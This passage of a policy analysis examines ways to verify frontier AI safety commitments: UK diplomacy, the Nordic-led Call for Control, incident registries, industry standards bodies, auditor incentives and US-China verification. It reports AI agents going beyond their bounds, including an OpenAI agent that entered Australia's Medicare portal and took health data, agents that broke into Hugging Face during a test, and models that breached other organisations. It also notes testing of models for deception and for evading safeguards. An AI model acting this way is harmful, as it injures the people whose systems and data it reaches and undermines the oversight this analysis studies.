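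Britain's claim to be a broker also depends on the United States, one of the parties it would broker between. UK AISI has usually had privileged access to new American models. In September the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. The article also cites a person familiar with the British government's thinking, who said that Burnham's team wanted cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate Washington. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, worried that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the process if they could. If Britain avoids any text that Washington might dislike, other governments may doubt its neutrality.

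It is also unclear what Burnham would ask the G20 to sign. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's account of reporting by Politico in early December, says few people know what form the compact will take. A senior figure familiar with the government's discussions spoke of something like a "coalition of the willing". The article expects Burnham to avoid any substantial move in Miami and to begin with private talks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board.

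The timetable is another weakness. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the summit (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He told the same committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Yet Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so a delay at the G20 could also delay action at home.

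### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland took a more open approach. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN's headquarters in New York. The official text, on the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) page, contains three requests:

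- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
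- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders who signed therefore see regional organisations mainly as coordinators. They mention verification only for the new global institution, although "trusted evaluation" could include a regional body testing models for members that cannot do so themselves, such as small countries with no AI safety institute. So far the European Commission, whose president Ursula von der Leyen signed, is the only regional organisation represented among the endorsers.

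The wording is cautious on the most important points. States would only "explore" an institution, and one that "enables" verification might send out inspectors, accredit private ones, or merely write rules by which states check each other. The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, but a government would have to make testing a legal duty.

Leaders of 20 states have signed the statement, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and Britain are not among them. Press lists conflict on France, but the official page does not include it. That page lists 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so some news reports mistakenly refer to 22 countries. Other leaders can still sign.

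Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the signatories as a mix of democratic and non-democratic "middle powers" and the statement as "just a call to action". Canada and the Commission support both the Call and the smaller board, so they evidently do not see them as alternatives.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. He urged member states to explore an institution with the three functions named in the Call, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Only the member states can create such a body and pay for it.

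The UN already has part of the scientific base. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the General Assembly in 2025, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. On the day of the Call's launch, Guterres also welcomed the panel's new brief on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI labs and safety institutes, to engage with the panel. The panel can help governments agree on what the dangers are. It has no authority to enter a company, so it depends on published research and on what developers and institutes volunteer.

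A UN setting does not guarantee that everyone has a voice either. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former OECD chief of staff, criticises the Security Council's September meeting on AI. Apart from member states' representatives, the speakers were technology executives and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel. None of these outside speakers came from the Global South or civil society. Many Council members also said that the Council's work should not encroach on other UN agencies, which makes it harder to establish who would be in charge.

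### Why coordination may not need inspection

Neither proposal has yet given anyone the right to inspect a developer. Mengesha, who proposed the registry of emergency plans, explains why such a body might still be worth having.

His argument concerns what people expect of one another. Suppose that a joint response to an AI emergency, such as several countries shutting off a rogue agent's access to computing power, is worth *B* to each country, but only if enough of them take part. Being ready to respond costs each country *c*, and each believes there is a probability *p* that the others will be ready too. Preparing is then worthwhile only if:

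*p* × *B* > *c*

If *B* is 100 and *c* is 30, a country should prepare when it thinks the others are more than 30% likely to do so. Otherwise it will stay unprepared, even if every other country is willing to cooperate. A registry can raise this likelihood, *p*, just by letting each government see the others' plans.

Mengesha points to experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. He thinks cooperation on frontier AI has the same weakness, because developers and governments disagree about which risks are intolerable and cannot tell how others would react.

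He concludes that coordination should start where it can, within one country, between two allies or in a single industry, because global agreement on threats, standards and enforcement is unrealistic while states distrust each other. These small groups should use compatible procedures so that they can join up later. He cites the International Health Regulations, which oblige states to report disease outbreaks that may spread across borders. Countries' capacity to carry out the regulations has lagged behind their formal commitments, and he takes this as a reason to start practising early.

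The argument has limits, some of which Mengesha acknowledges. Companies could file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out, and governments could mistake a full registry for real preparedness. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans. He also suggests that participants post bonds that they would forfeit if they did not act as promised.

A deeper problem is that knowing the others' plans helps only if each party wants to act when the others do. Mengesha himself describes preparedness as a public good, which benefits everyone while a few bear the cost. A country may therefore prefer to let others pay, even if it is sure that they will. A developer that has promised to stop training a dangerous model has a stronger temptation to break its promise, because secretly continuing could give it a lead over rivals that have stopped. Nobody would rely on such a promise without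 a way to check it.

Incident reporting depends less on inspectors, because a victim or journalist may later expose an incident that the developer concealed. In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an incident registry and standards on containing AI systems. The registry could begin with voluntary reports from companies and victims. A containment standard would be harder to police, because someone would have to examine how a developer isolates its agents during tests before outsiders could know whether it complied.

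### The Medicare intrusion

A case in Australia shows what shared reporting might achieve. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Later that month Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that OpenAI's agents had hacked the Medicare site and stolen health data, mitk.am reported. Australia and other countries endorsed the Call for Control that week.

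OpenAI notified Canberra 10 to 40 days after discovering the incident, depending on when in August it found out. If a shared duty had imposed the two-day limit that the EU's Code of Practice applies when critical infrastructure is affected, Australia would have known by 2 September at the latest, 8 to 38 days earlier than it did. It could have secured the portal and warned patients sooner. Other governments could have searched their own records for signs of the same agent, if the rules had also required Australia or OpenAI to pass the warning on.

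The EU's reporting duty does not fill this gap, because reports under the Act go to European authorities. Australia would have had to hope that those authorities would share them. This is perhaps the clearest practical argument for a body with members in several regions, since the next victim could be in any of them.

However, a reporting duty would not have prevented the intrusion or shortened the month or more in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring by OpenAI or stronger defences on the portal might have helped. A duty to search past records after a first serious incident might also have helped, because OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a thorough search then could have turned up the earlier intrusion in Australia. Even with a reporting duty, Canberra could not have known whether OpenAI's account was complete unless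 someone outside the company examined the agent's logs.

A technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could not directly require OpenAI to report incidents. Its members would have to pass laws with the same reporting form and deadline, so that OpenAI could send one report to all of them. Britain said in October that it was considering a law on serious AI incidents, which could become part of this arrangement.

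The members would also need to agree on what kind of event they were reporting. Gina Neff, who directs a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, rejected the description of the Medicare case as the work of a rogue agent and called it a cybercrime against a state. If a report can be used as evidence in a criminal case, the company has a reason to disclose as little as it can, but ruling out that use may mean a government has to give up a prosecution to get a warning.

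### A small group or a universal one

The essay in IPS Journal argues that governments can act fast when they build a body for one purpose. They created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. A small technology board could follow that pattern. Its members would have fewer texts to negotiate and would find it easier to share sensitive details, such as how an agent got through a particular defence. If those details were shared with all UN members, they might reach a government that would use them to attack.

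The same essay cites the agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax, which the OECD brokered in 2021, as an example of how such a body can fail. The effort collapsed when President Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States. A small group is especially vulnerable to such a withdrawal if one member supplies most of what the others need.

A count, by headquarters country, of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments shows how much each group would lose without the United States.

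| Group of states | Seoul signatories based there |
|---|---|
| States that endorsed the Call for Control | 3 of 20 |
| G7 | 13 of 20 |
| G7 without the United States | 2 of 20 |
| G20 countries | 18 of 20 |

The count is crude, because it gives a small company the same weight as OpenAI. Still, it shows that the Call, though addressed to the whole world, has so far attracted the home governments of only three companies, which are Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The Commission's endorsement adds some power over companies that sell in Europe. The G7 covers many more companies, but nearly all of them are American, and none of the three Chinese signatories is included. The G20 includes the home governments of all but the two Emirati companies, which is the best argument for Burnham's choice of forum. But the G20 also lets Washington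 and Beijing block anything they dislike, and Washington has already rejected global oversight.

The best membership therefore depends on what the body does. An incident network needs potential victims as much as it needs developers' home governments, so the 20 states behind the Call could usefully start one among themselves and let others join. They could send every member a short warning and share the technical details with a smaller group, much like the levels of access Mengesha proposes. A body that tests models before release needs access to them, and Britain, which has one of the most experienced testing institutes and close ties to Washington, found in September that its access could depend on American approval. A board led by Canada would have little reason to expect better terms.

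## The case for an industry standards body and private auditors

A frontier developer can open its systems to a private auditor by signing a contract, without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty or for Washington to decide whether Britain may see a model. The contract can name the people who will see the company's secrets, and the company can sue if those secrets leak. It would have little hope of successfully suing a foreign government. Private accountants already audit companies' books, and private societies inspect ships.

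A private body may also find it easier to hire qualified staff. People who can test frontier models properly are scarce and increasingly work for private companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A body with industry funding could pay them nearly as much as developers do. Governments face political obstacles to hiring as well as tight budgets. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned in July 2026 after about three months, as Kahn reports in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

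Supporters also expect a private body to adapt faster. It could replace a test as soon as advances in models made it obsolete, whereas a regulator may have to consult, draft and defend a new rule. A private body may also be the only option available in the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, said that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

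### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published the most detailed version of the idea on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States establish a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose benchmarks and a threshold for each. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the developer released it openly.

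Developers would then share each such model with the body before release. Its staff would test for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that touch on national security. The body would consult developers when designing its first tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter.

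Taking part would be voluntary until the tests proved "effective and robust". After that, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

When developers must submit models and who controls the board both matter a good deal for verification. Hassabis would have developers submit models "up to 30 days" before release, which sets a maximum. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, but under Hassabis's wording a developer could submit a model two days before launch. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis envisaged a board with an independent majority, but in his written proposal he promises only that it would include independent experts and representatives of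 open-source developers.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. He had reason to think other developers would agree. In June an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Developers could plan more easily around a known test with a known deadline. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the proposal within a day or so, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

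Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but asked for a clear plan to make it compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies met its standards. Hassabis's text gives no date for that change and no measure of when the tests would be good enough. Without either, a developer that disliked the results could keep arguing that the tests weren't ready.

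### What makes FINRA work

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Much of its power comes from federal law, which obliges nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join. Members' fees fund it. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their records, and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. An expelled firm usually can no longer do business with the public.

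The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to court. FINRA must also reserve more board seats for public representatives than for industry representatives.

The SEC's role matters legally as well as practically. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, which argued that a private organisation could not lawfully exercise such power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that immediate expulsion put too much government power in private hands. It did not rule that FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court declined in June 2025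 to hear the case.

A compulsory AI standards body would probably face a similar challenge. If the body failed a model and the developer immediately lost access to the American market, the developer could rely on Alpine's argument. Congress could answer that argument by letting a federal agency review the decision before it takes effect. But someone would then have to keep the model off the market during the review, and the agency would need enough expertise to judge the test. A private body is supposed to make up for the shortage of that expertise in government.

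FINRA's record is mixed even with these powers. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records.

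### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The developers' own plan no longer includes the federal supervision that Hassabis proposed. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. Their working name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

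*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted a federal partner, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had also publicly opposed new controls. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

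*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, has the most detail on what the authority would do. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. That last task would give any verifier an agreed definition of compliance to measure against, which would help because Stelling and colleagues found the Seoul frameworks too vague to check.

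The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some of those involved doubt it has the resources to keep up. The planners also had not decided who could join. They did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though the standards might apply to those companies once their models were capable enough.

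Candidates for the body's leading posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's two posts show how hard it will be to find experts with no ties to the companies they would judge.

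Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking it, even if they do so for safety. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that developers can coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, called himself "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to keep out rivals (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)). Federal supervision might have reassured him, because a public agency could have stopped the standards from shutting out newcomers. A purely private authority can still write tests and certify auditors, but asking its members to slow down would carry more legal risk without that supervision.

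### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, six companies signed a different arrangement with President Trump. The official name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the press also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, describes four undertakings:

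- Each company will have robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
- An internal team with enough authority will make sure that the company applies the controls.
- An external auditor will evaluate how well the company has done both.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee the team and consider the auditor's reports.

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their chief executives had opposed common standards. They may have signed because each company designs its own controls and picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The accord is compatible with Zuckerberg's position, reported in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), that individual companies should be responsible for the safety of their own products.

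Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls, including controls to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards (Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*). The planned Standards Authority could supply those standards if it opens in time.

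The accord is voluntary, but the FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, so it might act against a signatory that advertised an audit it never had. The Cato Institute sees this as a way to combine flexible promises with real enforcement. It also points out that nobody has defined "robust", that the penalties are unclear, and that companies don't know whether a good audit would protect them from a lawsuit. The White House could therefore enforce the accord harshly against a company it disliked and overlook the failures of one it favoured.

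None of the AI schemes yet combines FINRA's main powers.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who supervises it | What a company risks by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nearly all firms that trade for the public, by law | The SEC | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Hassabis's proposal | Frontier developers, as volunteers at first | The federal government | Exclusion from the American market, once tests are compulsory |
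| Standards Authority, as reported in September | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided | No government body | Undecided |
| White House accord | Six signatories, as volunteers | The White House, without a legal process | Possibly an FTC lawsuit |

### Evaluators inside the company

Standards and annual audits may miss a great deal in a company whose models change every few weeks. On 12 September Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also have independent evaluators with "employee-like access". An evaluator inside the company could follow a model through training, learn of problems before they reached a formal report, and question the engineers who had seen them.

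OpenAI presented its programme on 16 November. Staff from four AI safety and research organisations will become "embedded assessors", each looking at particular aspects of safety. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said they would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that each assessor has a narrow remit and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they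 must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

This last rule is a serious weakness, because an employee who thinks the company is hiding a danger would have to tell the company before telling an assessor. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can ask the company for a formal statement about something they have learned informally.

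The programme is still an improvement on testing a finished model for a few days before release. But OpenAI decides what its assessors see, and it gave them less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. The assessors have no legal right to the access they get. The European Commission does have a legal right to access, but has given no public sign of using it.

Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient, but they also have strong incentives to exaggerate faults or copy good ideas. Most developers would therefore probably want a neutral organisation to act as an intermediary.

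### The Hugging Face investigation

Private organizations have already investigated one serious incident, the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the attack in August 2026. In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI basic questions about the summer's incidents.

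Speed is an advantage, but the two groups could examine the attack only after the damage was done. They also had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records, which an investigator needs to work out what an agent did and why. A company can choose to let outsiders examine only the incidents that have become public. Hugging Face made this attack public in July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet.

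### When the inspected company pays

In most of these schemes, the company being inspected pays the inspector and often chooses it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the investments that the banks were selling, and public trust in the ratings collapsed when many of those investments failed. An auditor can become lenient without being corrupt if it knows that a harsh report may lose it the next contract.

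Suppose that an auditor finds a serious fault. Let *V* be the value of its future work for the developer, and *q* the probability that reporting the fault will lose it that work. If it stays silent, let *d* be the probability that someone discovers this later, and *P* what the auditor would then lose. Reporting is in its financial interest only if:

*q* × *V* < *d* × *P*

In a hypothetical case where *V* is $10 million and *q* is 50%, the auditor expects to lose $5 million by reporting the fault. If *P* is $30 million and *d* is 10%, it expects to lose $3 million by staying silent. Many auditors would report the fault anyway, but a verification system shouldn't depend on auditors doing this at their own expense.

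The most familiar remedy is to pool the fees, so that every developer pays into a fund that pays the auditors. Hassabis's standards body would work roughly like this, since the industry would finance the whole body instead of hiring separate inspectors. Pooling does little if each developer still chooses its auditor, because a strict auditor could still lose the work. If the standards body assigns auditors instead, *q* falls close to zero for any one developer.

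The industry as a whole could still put pressure on the body that manages the fund. FINRA pools its fees and has a public majority on its board, yet critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accuse it of favouring the brokerages that pay for it. Public members can also develop conflicts of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations would therefore have neutral funders, rather than industry, pay for the most sensitive task, deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use.

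Published reports raise *d*, the chance of discovery, because other researchers can check the auditor's reasoning and former employees can contradict it. Some findings are too dangerous to print in full, such as the steps a model took to break into a power company's network. The auditor could give those details to a government and still publish its verdict, its methods and the access it had. Readers would at least learn whether the auditor had spoken to employees freely or only to those on an approved list.

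Government accreditation raises *P*, because an auditor that hid a fault could lose its licence and, with it, all its clients. Legislators in two American states have put parts of this idea into bills. California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Supporters now usually call such bodies independent verification organisations. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Such a defence gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also more reason to choose a lenient verifier, so the scheme would depend on the attorney general removing verifiers that certified too easily.

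The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is weaker than a licence if the agency does not test auditors' competence, but it would at least show who was working as an auditor and who had attracted complaints.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Under SB 315, independent auditors will check every year, starting in 2028, whether large frontier developers comply with the law (Tam, in *United States*). But the problem of payment remains unless the state also controls how developers choose and pay the auditors.

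An independent auditor also needs a right of access to developers' models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the need for independent verification of safety claims as two separate gaps. Pooled fees and assigned auditors would let auditors write harsh reports without risking their income, but would not give them access to a system if the developer refused. At present outside evaluators work under non-disclosure agreements and negotiate access for each release, so a developer may not invite a strict evaluator back for the next one.

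The known terms of the White House accord include none of the four remedies. Each signatory will choose its own auditor, and presumably pay it, and no government will license the auditor or require it to publish. Adding the remedies would not require a new treaty. The signatories could ask the Standards Authority to assign auditors paid from a common fund, and the White House could ask for a public summary of each report. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, so the contracts they sign this month will show how much auditor independence they will accept.

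## The case that only the host states can verify

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to switch off its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but obeyed the order, which used rules written for physical goods. The European Commission could have withdrawn the models only from Europeans, and only after a procedure.

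Those who think only the host states can verify frontier AI commitments begin with the power these states have over the companies. Eleven of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in the United States and three in China. The two governments can search these companies' offices, question their staff and prosecute them. The United States also has some leverage over companies elsewhere, because it controls exports of the most advanced chips.

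A verifier also has to convince the governments that are being asked to hold back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If so, a certificate that satisfies Norway but not the Pentagon or the Chinese leadership will not lead either power to hold back a model.

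Host states also have secrets to protect. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a technical lead of even a few months could be an important advantage. A government that believes this will not want international inspectors near a model's weights, since any inspector could leak them and some may come from countries friendly to the rival. In September the White House restricted what American developers could show even to Britain. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a third party's finding decide whether it must stop training a model while its rival continues.

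People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. President Trump rejects global oversight, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a strong American regulator, and some researchers want the two powers to verify each other's promises.

### Washington's refusal

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Washington is very unlikely to help a UN agency get into an American laboratory while he is president.

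In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this view, an overseer that slowed American developers would make the United States less safe. But Bessent also said that any AI-based attack one sees comes from Chinese models (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). That is wrong, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations.

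Frudd reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value". He seems willing to discuss limits with China, the one government he regards as a competitor, but unwilling to accept them from a body in which 190 other governments have a say.

China's public position is different. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists among its evidence Xi's July speech in Shanghai on building a "just and equitable system for global AI governance". The speech does not show that China would admit foreign inspectors. Still, the outright refusal comes from the United States, and a later president could reverse it.

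### A regulator at home first

In June, Amodei set out his plan for a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. Unlike OpenAI's embedded assessors, an AI agency of this kind would not depend on a developer's invitation. The White House has shown little interest. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

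A domestic regulator would help a state make credible promises to other states, because a government cannot vouch for something it has no means of seeing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both governments would need a system requiring their own large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which ones to pass on. Similarly, Washington could not credibly promise Beijing a limit on training if no American official had the right to check.

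The usual objection is that China would catch up while American developers waited for approval. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

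The American lead may also be more durable than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They learn from American models, for instance by training on the models' answers. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

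Amodei's agency would test models before release, so it would mostly delay releases, which is the less harmful kind of delay. If the estimate is right, the United States could set up the agency without waiting for an agreement with China. But the gap with China would hold only if the unreleased models stayed secret, because theft would give Chinese developers access to them before release.

An American agency would have more trouble convincing China. Even in aviation, foreign authorities do not always wait for the home regulator. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model two days before the FAA did. The problem is mostly unsolved for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. It also warns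 that sovereignty and commercial interests may become obstacles before technology does.

### Checking each other

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, addresses this problem more directly. It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify and where the limits lie. Its twelve American, Chinese and European authors worked with the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that supports dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists.

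The paper starts by turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". A promise to keep AI under human control is too broad to inspect, but a promise that no training run in a certain data centre will use more than a certain amount of computing power gives an inspector something specific to check. The paper then considers three approaches, which it presents as complementary. As their names suggest, oversight-based verification relies on people examining a developer's conduct, proof-based verification on technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and data centres.

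Shih and colleagues also discuss how to develop verification tools that both countries trust, since neither China nor the United States is likely to rely on a monitoring device designed only by the other. They write that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so the paper is closer to a research agenda than a draft treaty. In the abstract, they call for work with public authorities and industry practitioners but assign no task to an international body. A neutral laboratory could still help, for example by testing a device before either side installed it.

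MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, points to arms control precedents for joint work on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and the exchange of missile data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* likewise argues that verification made nuclear agreements possible without naive trust. It also notes that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

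The most demanding proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust one another. The plan starts from the two host states but has room for other members.

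### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI between their governments. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), officials had held none since May 2024. At their Washington summit on 25 September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

The two governments describe much the same arrangement, but with different names and emphasis.

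| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The May agreement | Bessent spoke of it in interviews; no formal statement at first | A formal result of the summit |
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | "Respects the US side's wording" |
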